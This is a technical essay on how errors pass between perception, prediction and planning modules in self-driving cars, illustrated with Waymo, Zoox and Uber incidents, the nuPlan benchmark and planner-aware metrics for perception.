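A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether this remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. In one violation recorded by the Austin, Texas, school district, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA has yet to determine whether the remedy failed or what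 caused the later incidents.

At least one of them had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's mistake. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The planner acted on a wrong input, but its designers had also allowed one person's answer to override a correct stop. They could have required the car to wait whenever its sensor data contradicted the answer.

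### Slowing for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how the car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept driving. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. Waymo left the report's entry for the cause blank.

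Waymo reports that the car detected the water only as "potentially untraversable", when the flooded section was in fact untraversable. Perception may therefore not have given the planner a reliable estimate of the water's depth. Slowing down gives the sensors more time to collect data on a flood, but this helps only if the planner will stop the car when necessary.

The probability of deep water at which the planner should stop the car depends on how harmful each mistake would be. If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the planner should stop whenever the probability of deep water is above about 1%. The threshold should be higher on a fast road, where an unnecessary stop is more dangerous because the car behind may hit the stopped car. An automated car could therefore detect the flood, estimate its depth well and still drive in because its developers had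 weighted the two mistakes badly.

Waymo first responded by restricting the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. On 11 May, NHTSA noted in a letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that the final remedy was still under development, and told Waymo to file an amended report describing it.

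Another Waymo recall may involve a missing rule. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision occurred. The planner needs a rule for how long an instruction applies after the person who gave it disappears from view. It is unclear whether Waymo's planner lacked one or perception failed to keep track of the officer.

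### Too much caution

Unnecessary braking can injure people behind the car. Suppose a motorcyclist follows 10 m behind a car, both at 50 km/h, and takes one second to react before braking at 6 m/s². If the car brakes at 3 m/s², the rider needs a gap of only 3 m. If it brakes at 6 m/s², the rider needs almost 14 m and hits the car.

Two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles in April 2024. In Las Vegas, the Zoox software braked too hard for a cyclist beside the car while a motorcyclist behind it sped up, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco four days later, Zoox told NHTSA, the software "incorrectly anticipated a collision" when a motorcyclist riding between lanes approached quickly and crossed behind the car from left to right. Claims Journal's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) adds that the overcautious braking could occur when the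 light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk.

The Las Vegas crash is consistent with a planner that gave too much weight to a small risk. The San Francisco crash could equally have begun with a bad forecast, and Zoox's description doesn't identify which module was at fault. In *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), NHTSA concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions, three of which injured someone. Zoox had argued that neither problem was a safety defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor, but it filed recall 25E019 in March 2025 "in light of NHTSA's position". It had already updated the software.

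In a second Zoox recall, several causes produced the same bad behaviour. Between August and December 2025, Zoox found 62 cases in which its vehicles had crossed a lane line unnecessarily at or near intersections, sometimes stopping in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) attributes the crossings to mislabelled double-parked vehicles, unexpected route changes and "poorly executed" attempts to keep intersections clear for cross traffic. The mislabelling points to perception and the route changes to planning, while a poorly executed manoeuvre could come from planning or control. Zoox does not say how many cases each cause explains. A test of the whole vehicle could have counted all 62 crossings without identifying any of these causes. Zoox had to find them to correct the software, and its first update solved only part of the problem.

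### When every path is bad

If the pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead instead of 23 m, a car travelling at 50 km/h hits her at about 41 km/h even if it brakes correctly. At 30 km/h, it would have stopped in 10 m. If the planner made a mistake, it was driving at 50 km/h past a gap the car's sensors could not see into.

The same issue arises in a real collision. On 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica and was struck by a Waymo car. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo reported to NHTSA that the child had minor injuries, and the agency is investigating. A test that started when the child appeared would measure only how well the car braked, so a fair test has to start early enough to include the choice of speed.

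*LLM-Assist* (2024) adds a second planner, based on a language model, that takes over when the best candidate path from the planner PDM-Closed scores below a threshold. But the score is based on other road users keeping their current speed, so the second planner may not take over when a pedestrian standing at the kerb is about to run into the road.

### Testing a planner with perfect inputs

To test a planner alone, engineers give it the correct positions and speeds of everything around the car. Karnchanachari and colleagues built the nuPlan dataset from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Their labelling software could use later sensor data to correct earlier tracks. A car on the road cannot do this, so the planner receives much cleaner tracks in the test than it would in traffic.

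Dauner and colleagues tested planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, each lasting 15 seconds. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's. In the closed-loop tests, other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). All scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
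|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned, ignores other road users) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rule-based) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The recorded human driving | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner tested, although it receives no information about other road users. An open-loop standard for planners would therefore have favoured one that cannot respond to pedestrians. The closed-loop results are more useful, but PDM-Closed picks its paths with nearly the same formula that the benchmark uses to grade them. Its score of 93 shows that it meets the benchmark's criteria well, but is much weaker evidence that those criteria cover what matters on the road.

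Dauner and colleagues point out that the tests include no missed objects, position errors or map errors. The recordings also exclude night and heavy rain. Simulated pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, even if the car does something different, so a pedestrian who waited for the human driver will also wait for the planner.

The benchmark would probably have missed most of the failures in the recalls as well. Its list of object types doesn't include flood water, and its score has no rule for school buses. It counts only collisions that are the planner's fault, so a planner that brakes too hard and gets hit from behind might lose only some points for comfort, which has the lowest weight. Developers could add a rule for school buses, but the benchmark might still have missed Waymo's fault because it uses perfect inputs, and the fault appeared only when the planner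 received forecasts from the new prediction software.

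## How errors change as they pass from one module to the next

In traffic, a planner receives positions, speeds and forecasts that contain errors, unlike the perfect inputs of a benchmark. Each earlier module may have enlarged an error, removed it or turned it into a different kind.

### Small errors in speed become large errors in position

Suppose a woman is standing still on the pavement, 1 m from the car's path. The tracker has her position right but gives her a false speed of 0.5 m/s towards the road. A forecast that extends this motion moves her 0.5 m after one second and 1.5 m after three, which puts her in the car's path. The planner may then brake unnecessarily.

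If the tracker's errors in position, speed and acceleration are *e*₀, *e*ᵥ and *e*ₐ, the error in this kind of forecast after time *t* is

*e*(*t*) = *e*₀ + *e*ᵥ*t* + ½*e*ₐ*t*²

An error in the estimated position carries over unchanged into the predicted position, while the effect of a speed error grows in proportion to time and that of an acceleration error grows with the square of time. An acceleration error of 0.5 m/s² adds 2.25 m to the position error after three seconds.

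Most speed errors start as position errors, because a tracker that relies on cameras or lidar calculates speed from successive positions. Suppose each measured position has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the sensors deliver ten frames a second, and the tracker fits a straight line through the positions it has.

| Frames in the track | Typical speed error | Resulting position error after 3 s |
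|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 m/s | 4.2 m |
| 5 | 0.32 m/s | 0.95 m |
| 10 | 0.11 m/s | 0.33 m |

The forecast is nearly useless with two frames but good enough with ten to tell the pavement from the road. However, a longer history makes the forecast slower to show that the woman has just started walking, because the line is fitted through a full second of positions.

Losing a track is therefore more serious than a detection score suggests. If the tracker drops the woman for a moment and then starts a new track, her position is immediately correct again, but her speed estimate goes back to the one in the first row of the table. The same thing happens when an object's class changes, if the software then discards the object's history.

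### Trackers and fusion can remove errors or preserve them

Suppose a detector reports an object that isn't there at a given spot in 1% of frames, independently each time, and the tracker accepts a new object only after three detections in a row. The chance that three given frames all contain this error is one in a million, so the tracker removes almost all such errors.

If a reflection produces the ghost in three consecutive frames, the tracker accepts it. A tracker that drops an object after nine missed detections then keeps the ghost for about 0.9 s after the detector stops reporting it. A car braking at 6 m/s² loses 19 km/h in that time. Developers cannot simply shorten this period, because the same rule preserves the track of a pedestrian who walks behind a van.

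Fusion has a similar double effect. A common method weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance. Suppose the camera places a pedestrian 2 m to the right of the car's path with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and the lidar places her 1 m to the right with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The lidar gets 25 times the weight, and the fused position is 1.04 m. If the lidar is right, fusion has removed nearly all of the camera's error.

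But the weights depend on the uncertainty each sensor reports. If the lidar has slipped out of alignment and the camera was right, fusion has discarded the correct answer. The fused estimate has a reported standard deviation of 0.098 m, so the planner receives a position wrong by almost ten standard deviations. Comparing the two sensors might not reveal the problem, because with their stated uncertainties they would disagree by this much about one time in twenty by chance.

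### What a single best guess leaves out

Some interfaces pass on only the most likely value. Suppose a man is 1 m outside the car's path, and the tracker's best estimate of his sideways speed is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s. If the tracker passes on only the zero, the forecast leaves him where he is and the planner detects no conflict. If it also passes on the standard deviation, the same measurements give a forecast position with a standard deviation of 1.5 m after three seconds, and a probability of about 25% that he has reached the car's path.

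The same problem arises with object classes. If a person pushing a bicycle scores 0.52 as a cyclist and 0.48 as a pedestrian, an interface that carries only one label passes on "cyclist", and the predictor may forecast that the person will move along the lane instead of across it. A small change in the image can switch the label and therefore the forecast. Autoware's object list can hold several labels and covariances, but they help only if the predictor uses them.

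The tracker also usually discards the uncertainty about which detection in a new frame belongs to which person. When two pedestrians pass close together, it may join the first half of one path to the second half of the other, which can look like one person turning sharply. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* (2022) proposes a predictor that doesn't treat every match as fully reliable. It measures how well each new detection fits the existing track and uses this measure to set how much to update its representation of the person's movement.

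### Forecasting from real detections

Researchers usually train and score predictors on labelled tracks, in which every person has a complete and correct history. *Trajectory Forecasting from Detection with Uncertainty-Aware Motion Encoding* objects that a predictor in use gets its tracks from a detector and a tracker, both of which make errors. *RealTraj* (2024) describes a pedestrian predictor that skips tracking. Its input is the set of detected positions in each recent frame, with no record of which position belongs to whom. This prevents a tracker's mistakes from reaching the forecast, but the predictor has to match positions to people itself, and engineers lose an intermediate result they could have checked.

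The forecasting accuracy lost by using real detections is hard to measure, because a predictor makes no forecast for a person whom perception has missed. *Towards Robust Human Trajectory Prediction in Raw Videos* (2021) describes two ways to measure it. Several research groups match detections to labelled boxes in the current frame, using an IoU of 0.5, and report the forecasting error at a fixed recall, such as 80%. Another group matches the forecast paths to the paths people later took and plots the error at every level of recall.

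Forecasting error depends on recall, the share of pedestrians that perception detects, because it is averaged only over the pedestrians detected. Suppose perception finds 80 of 100 pedestrians, and the average forecasting error for them is 0.8 m. The developers then lower the detection threshold, and perception finds 15 more people, who are distant or half hidden and whose forecasts are off by an average of 2.5 m. The overall error rises to 1.07 m, about a third worse, although the planner now knows about more people and the forecasts for the first 80 are unchanged. The five people still undetected do not count towards the error. A standard that limited forecasting error without fixing recall would reward a company for detecting fewer of the difficult pedestrians.

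Real detections also make it harder to assess the robustness of a single module, because a predictor trained on clean tracks receives different inputs in the car, even on the same street in the same weather. Every update to the detector changes those inputs again. A certificate for a predictor is therefore valid only to the extent that the test tracks match those the current perception software produces.

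### The car's response changes what it sees next

Errors also travel from the end of the chain back to the beginning, because the car's movement changes what its sensors measure. Suppose a camera 1.5 m above the road estimates a pedestrian's distance from the point where her feet touch the ground. At 23 m, her feet appear 3.7° below the horizontal. When the car brakes, its nose and the camera tilt down by 1°, so her feet appear only 2.7° below the camera's axis. If the software does not correct for the tilt, it estimates her distance as about 31 m.

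At 50 km/h, a car must decelerate at about 3.1 m/s² to stop in 31 m, compared with 4.2 m/s² to stop in 23 m. The planner may therefore ease off the brakes, which lifts the nose, corrects the distance estimate and makes the car brake hard again. Measuring the car's pitch removes this particular problem, but testing the camera software on recordings from a smoothly driven car might never reveal it.

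Feedback can also help. If the car slows down at the first uncertain sign of a pedestrian, the detector gets more frames to find her before the car reaches her. If the detector misses her and the car keeps going, she appears larger in each new image and becomes easier to detect, but the car has less distance left to stop. The same detector can therefore produce different sequences of errors with a cautious planner than with a less cautious one, and its miss rate on recorded data cannot show this difference.

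### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues put many of these mechanisms into a single scheme, the System Error Propagation Graph, to compare 121 papers on attacks against vehicle sensors. Each node in the graph stands for interference with a sensor, an error inside a component, or a physical consequence such as a collision or needless braking. Nodes have a few rough attributes. One is continuity, which is low for an error that lasts a single frame, medium for one that appears in several frames but not reliably, and high for one that appears in every frame. Another is how close to the car the error takes effect.

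Arrows connect the nodes, and an error passes along an arrow only if the error's attributes meet that arrow's condition. An arrow can start from several nodes, so the graph can represent sensor fusion, where an error in one sensor's data gets through only if it outweighs the data from the other sensors.

Interference can make a false vehicle appear at medium distance ahead of the car. Under the graph's rules, an error needs at least medium continuity to corrupt a track and high continuity to corrupt a forecast. Interference that works in fewer than 90% of frames has medium continuity at best, so it cannot corrupt a forecast by itself. But the tracker fills in the missing frames, which can raise the continuity to high. The false vehicle must also appear to move. The predictor then extends its motion until its path crosses the car's, which turns the false object into a conflict close enough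 to trigger hard braking.

A shorter route leads from a false detection directly to hard braking, but it requires a false object very near the car, which is difficult to create with modern sensors. The longer route is therefore more practical, although it passes through more modules. The tracker and predictor on that route may both work as designed, and better gap-filling by the tracker makes the false vehicle more convincing.

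The graph supports the premise that fooling one component need not harm the vehicle, because it shows what would have to be true for an error to cause harm. But it gives no probabilities, and Zhang and colleagues do not measure how often the premise holds. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences, and 15 others gave feedback, which should have caught many mistakes. A safety case would still need a probability for each arrow. It would also need to cover ordinary errors. Nobody controls their continuity, but it can be high when the cause lasts, as with a pedestrian's unusual posture.

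### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg just before ten at night as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with a human operator behind the wheel. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car's software recorded.

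| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, from here on) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
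| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Uber's software forecast an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored its past positions. The software treated objects in the class "other" as stationary because they had no goal.

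The radar estimated Herzberg's speed when it first detected her. When the lidar detected her 0.4 s later, the software treated her as a new object and discarded the estimate. It erased her tracking history again each time it changed her classification. When her classification stayed the same long enough for the software to forecast movement, it assumed she was heading along the left lane, although she was walking across it. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software could still have forecast her crossing from her measured speed if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

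The planner's output was reasonable given its input. With 1.5 s left, it planned to steer to the right of an object that the system had classified as stationary. After another 0.3 s, the system had reclassified the object as a bicycle in the car's own lane, and there was no longer room to steer around it.

The emergency response then used up most of the remaining time. The software could slow the car at no more than 7 m/s² and increase that deceleration at no more than 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required more, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The car was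 doing 39 mph (63 km/h) when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 s before it hit Herzberg.

The recorded speeds show how much stopping distance the car lost because of the wrong forecasts. The car needed about 42 m to stop from 44.6 mph within its own braking limits. It was about 50 m from the point of impact when the software first classified Herzberg as a bicycle, so a correct forecast at that moment would have left time to stop. It was about 22 m away when the software recognised the emergency, and it covered about 19 of those metres while the software suppressed braking. According to NTSB, police found that the SUV could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 m if braking had begun instantly. No real system responds instantly, but even late full braking would have greatly reduced the impact speed.

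A much simpler system might have done better. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off while it was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The braking system began to brake 1.4 s before impact, avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Uber's software had detected her four seconds before the simulated braking began, but this early detection did not prevent the crash.

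It is not obvious which test of a single module would have exposed the danger. A detection test would have counted the software's detection of Herzberg 5.6 s before impact as a success. A classification test would have recorded one misclassified pedestrian, without showing that the software also discarded her speed each time it changed her class. A prediction test with labelled tracks would have supplied the correct class and unbroken history that were missing in the crash. The weakness was in a rule for what to do when another module changed an object's class.

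Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem either. Those were ordinary trips, which gave little evidence of how the vehicle would handle people crossing between junctions at night. A closed-loop test with a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road might have revealed the problem quickly, had one been included.

After the crash, Uber changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its class changes, and so that the car brakes as hard as its limits allow even when it cannot avoid a collision. Uber told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This is plausible, given how early the sensors detected her, but Uber already knew the exact scene the software had to handle.

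### Closed lanes, April to November 2026

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

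Waymo attributes the April events to a failure of recognition. It says that in May the software wrongly prioritised other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. A recognition failure suggests a fault in perception or the map, while a wrong priority suggests one in planning, so the "and/or" leaves open which module was at fault. The phrase appears in the first version of the report, which NHTSA received on 17 June, and in the amended version of 2 July, three days after the last car had received the corrected software. The amended version's entry for the cause is blank. By contrast, in its recall over flooded roads the month before, Waymo had told NHTSA that the car detected the water.

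Waymo's correction changed several stages of the system. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them higher priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also improved how it identified planned closures and gave its remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that Waymo updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. Its second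 freeway recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. None of the events that led to the recall caused a collision or injury, according to Claims Journal, and in late November Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

In June, the safety specialist Philip Koopman criticised Waymo in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* for continuing to drive after a quick fix that failed, as he says it had also done with floods and school buses. The April and May events show how such a fix can fail. Better information about planned closures helps a car that would otherwise miss a sign at the ramp, but it does much less for a car already on the freeway that steers between cones to get away from something else.

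### Which module was at fault?

Waymo's "and/or" can be an accurate description. Suppose a car approaches a hazard in its lane, and cones close the adjacent lane. Perception gives a probability of 0.4 that the cones mark a closure. The planner assigns a penalty of 10 to driving in a closed lane and a penalty of 5 to staying behind the hazard. The expected penalty for changing lanes is 0.4 × 10 = 4, which is less than 5, so the car drives between the cones.

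If perception had given a probability of 0.6, or if the planner had assigned a cost of 15 to closed lanes, the expected cost would have been 6 and the car would have stayed in its lane. Correcting either module prevents the event, so an engineer who asks "would it have happened without this error?" will identify both errors as causes. The figures are invented, and the filings do not show whether Waymo's planner weighs risks in this way, but any planner that combines uncertain perception with priorities can fail like this.

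The Uber crash had even more such links. It might not have happened if the software had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, kept her tracking history, allowed for people crossing outside crosswalks, or braked without a one-second delay, or if Uber had left Volvo's emergency braking on. NTSB, however, gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It named Uber's poor risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

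Attribution is difficult even inside a single module. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Error Propagation in Multi-Stage Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a camera system with three stages, which capture an image, detect objects and estimate their distance. An error at one stage may have arisen there or come from the stage before, and the record of errors does not show which. The researchers therefore estimate a probability. In their model, the rate of errors at stage *s* is

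*λ*ₛ(*t*) = *λ*ₛ⁰ + Σᵢ *Mω* exp(−*ω*(*t* − *t*ᵢ))

Here *λ*ₛ⁰ is the rate of errors that arise at the stage itself, and the sum runs over the times *t*ᵢ of earlier errors at the previous stage. Each of those earlier errors causes an average of *M* further errors, and *ω* determines how quickly an error's influence fades.

Suppose the detector produces 0.1 errors per second on its own, *M* is 0.5 and *ω* is 2 per second. If the detector makes an error half a second after the only recent image error, the image error adds 0.37 per second to the detector's error rate. The probability that the detection error came from the image error is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.1), or 79%. Pan and colleagues tested their model in simulation, where they could introduce faults at a chosen stage, and it predicted errors better than the methods they compared it with. The model allows only one type of error at each stage. It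 also allows errors to affect only later stages, so it could not represent a car tilting its own camera when it brakes.

Companies have much better evidence than outsiders do. Waymo can examine what perception passed to the planner before each car drove between the cones, and can rerun the scene with one value corrected. But if correcting either of two values would have kept the car in its lane, the rerun can't show which module failed, because that depends on what each module was supposed to do. If Waymo's engineers had required perception to report a coned-off lane with a probability of at least 0.9 from 100 m away, then reporting 0.4 was a perception failure. If they had required the planner to stay out of any lane with a probability of closure above 0.2, then the planner failed. If they had written down neither requirement, then both modules met their requirements even though the car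 drove into a construction zone.

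## Measuring how much a module's error affects the driving

A missed pedestrian in the car's path lowers recall as much as a missed car parked two streets away. Engineers can tell such errors apart by running the planner on the true objects and again on the detected ones, then measuring how much the plan changes. They can also add errors to correct data and observe how the car responds.

### Comparing two plans

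Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a score of this kind for object detectors. Their planner is a neural network that learned from recorded drives. It divides the area around the car into squares 0.3 m wide and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at each moment over about the next four seconds. Let *P*ₜ(*x*) be the probability of square *x* at time *t* when the planner receives the true objects, and *Q*ₜ(*x*) the probability when it receives the detector's output. The planning KL-divergence (PKL) is

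PKL = Σₜ Σₓ *P*ₜ(*x*) ln(*P*ₜ(*x*) / *Q*ₜ(*x*))

It is zero when the two plans are identical and grows as they diverge.

Suppose two objects are nearby, a pedestrian who has stepped out 23 m ahead and a car in a car park beside the road. To keep the calculation short, suppose the planner evaluates only one moment and two positions, one short of the pedestrian and one past her. The probabilities are invented.

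| Detector's output | Car stops short | Car drives on | PKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Misses the car in the car park | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.0005 |
| Misses the pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.76 |

Either miss gives a recall of 50%, but missing the pedestrian produces a PKL more than 3,000 times higher.

Philion and colleagues tested PKL on nuScenes by removing five vehicles at a time from the correct object lists. PKL rose when the missing vehicles were closer or faster. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines average precision with errors in position, size, heading and speed, hardly changed. They also placed ghost objects at different points in a scene, and the most harmful positions were mostly along the car's likely path. In a survey using 75 scenes on which the two scores disagreed, people sided with PKL in 79% of 730 answers. This is modest support,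 because some comments suggested that not everyone had understood the task.

PKL needs a planner that produces probabilities, but many planners produce only a single path. If two such paths differ at all, the KL divergence between them is infinite. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) therefore replaces each single position with a narrow bell curve, which makes the score roughly the squared distance between the two paths. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids the divergence for the same reason.

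### A small change of plan can do more harm

A car that moves slightly to one side and hits a cone has changed its plan much less than a car that takes a long detour around the cone, but the detour loses only a few seconds. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) uses such cases to argue that a score should measure the consequences of an error instead of the change in behaviour.

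Their method applies to planners that choose the action with the highest expected utility. Let *a*\* be the best action given the true scene, *a* an alternative, and *U* the utility. The subscript "true" marks an average over the true scene, and "perceived" an average over the scene that perception reports. The effect of an error on the choice between the two actions is

Δ(*a*) = [*U*(*a*\*) − *U*(*a*)]perceived − [*U*(*a*\*) − *U*(*a*)]true

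The score is the lowest value of Δ over all the alternatives.

In their example, a car 2 m wide drives down the middle of a road 6 m wide. A cone stands 2 to 3 m to one side of the centre, but perception places it within 1 m of the centre, in the car's path. The penalty is 10 for hitting the cone and 5 for an emergency stop. In the true scene, driving on is better than stopping by 5. In the perceived scene it is worse by 5, so the car stops unnecessarily. Δ is therefore −5 − 5 = −10.

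The score can depend strongly on the planner's braking limit. Li and Yang consider two cars travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h), one that brakes at up to 4 m/s² and stops in about 30 m, and one that brakes at up to 6 m/s² and stops in about 20 m. PKL treats a missed obstacle as worse the closer it is, but Li and Yang's score ranks a miss at 30 m as the worst for the car with weaker braking, because that car would have hit an obstacle at 20 m even if it had detected it.

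That ranking makes sense only if impact speed hardly matters. By the usual stopping-distance formula, the gentler car would slow to about 32 km/h before reaching an obstacle at 20 m, and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive an impact at that speed than one at 50 km/h. Uber's 2018 software did not brake hard when braking could only reduce the impact speed. With a planner like that, a late miss would get almost no penalty from a utility-based score.

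Li and Yang, who work at the self-driving company QCraft, tested their score with the company's planner. When their score and PKL disagreed about which of two scenes contained the worse perception error, human drivers agreed with Li and Yang's score 61% of the time. They also scored a detector at 15 stages of its training. NDS tended to rise throughout, but neither PKL nor their own score improved much after the seventh stage. A team that relied on NDS might therefore keep training its detector with no benefit to the driving.

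### Forecasts that affect the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, apply the same idea to prediction. They start with a cost function that adds up penalties for leaving the lane, steering or braking hard, and coming close to others. They then calculate how sensitive this cost is to small changes in each forecast position, and give more weight to errors where the sensitivity is high:

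weighted error = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × errorᵢ

Here *N* is the number of road users. In one version, *w*ᵢ is 1 plus the amount by which the sensitivity at the forecast path exceeds the sensitivity at the true path, or 1 if it does not.

A simulation of two agents approaching each other head-on compared two forecasts that were equally far from the true path. The forecast that veered into the car's path had a sensitivity of 0.90, the one that veered away had 0.21, and the true path had 0.57. These values give the first forecast a weight of 1.33 and the second a weight of 1, so the two no longer score the same.

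This version gives extra weight only to forecasts that are more alarming than what happened. If a forecast has a pedestrian staying on the pavement but she walks into the road, the forecast's sensitivity is lower than that of her true path, so the weight stays at 1, even though this is the more dangerous mistake. Weighting each error by the sensitivity at the true path would correct this. Another problem, raised by Li and Yang, is that sensitivity to small changes may not show the effect of a large error.

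### Where a missed object could lead to a collision

Topan, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Dynamics-Aware Perception Zones for Obstacle Detection Safety Evaluation*, determine which objects matter without running a planner. They calculate a safety zone, the set of relative positions and speeds at which missing an object could lead to a collision. The calculation uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory that works out which situations two moving parties can reach from a given start. In its worst-case form, the car does its best to avoid a collision while the other party does whatever makes one most likely. If *ℓ* is the distance between them minus a safety margin, the value of a starting situation is

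*V* = max (car's actions) min (other's actions) minₜ *ℓ*(*t*)

The zone contains every situation in which *V* is zero or less.

An object's speed has a large effect on whether it is in the zone. For the car that needs 23 m to stop from 50 km/h, a stationary object straight ahead is in the zone at up to 23 m. An oncoming vehicle at 50 km/h that does not brake covers another 39 m in the 2.8 s the car takes to stop, so it is in the zone at up to 62 m. If a parked car and an oncoming one are both 40 m away, only the oncoming one is in the zone, but a score weighted by distance alone would treat them as equally important.

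Other researchers draw the zones differently. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses the distances from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) and also considers when the system detected each object. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) describes a method that assumes the car keeps to its lane and uses the map to limit where it could go.

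### From a confusion matrix to a probability of stopping

Zones and planner-based scores rank errors but do not give the probability that the car will do what it should. In *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a chapter of a Caltech thesis, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray calculate that probability from the detector's confusion matrix. The matrix records how often the detector reports each class of object correctly, as another class or not at all.

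In their example, a car approaches a pedestrian crossing in steps of 1 m. It must stop just before the crossing if a pedestrian is there, and must not stop otherwise. They ran a lidar detector on nuScenes data containing 23,500 labelled pedestrians. It reported 14,884 as pedestrians and 650 as other objects, and missed 7,966, which gives probabilities of 0.63, 0.03 and 0.34. At each step, the detector's report determines what the controller does, so the probability of moving from one state of the car (*s*) to the next (*s*′) is

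Pr(*s* → *s*′) = Σ Pr(report | true object)

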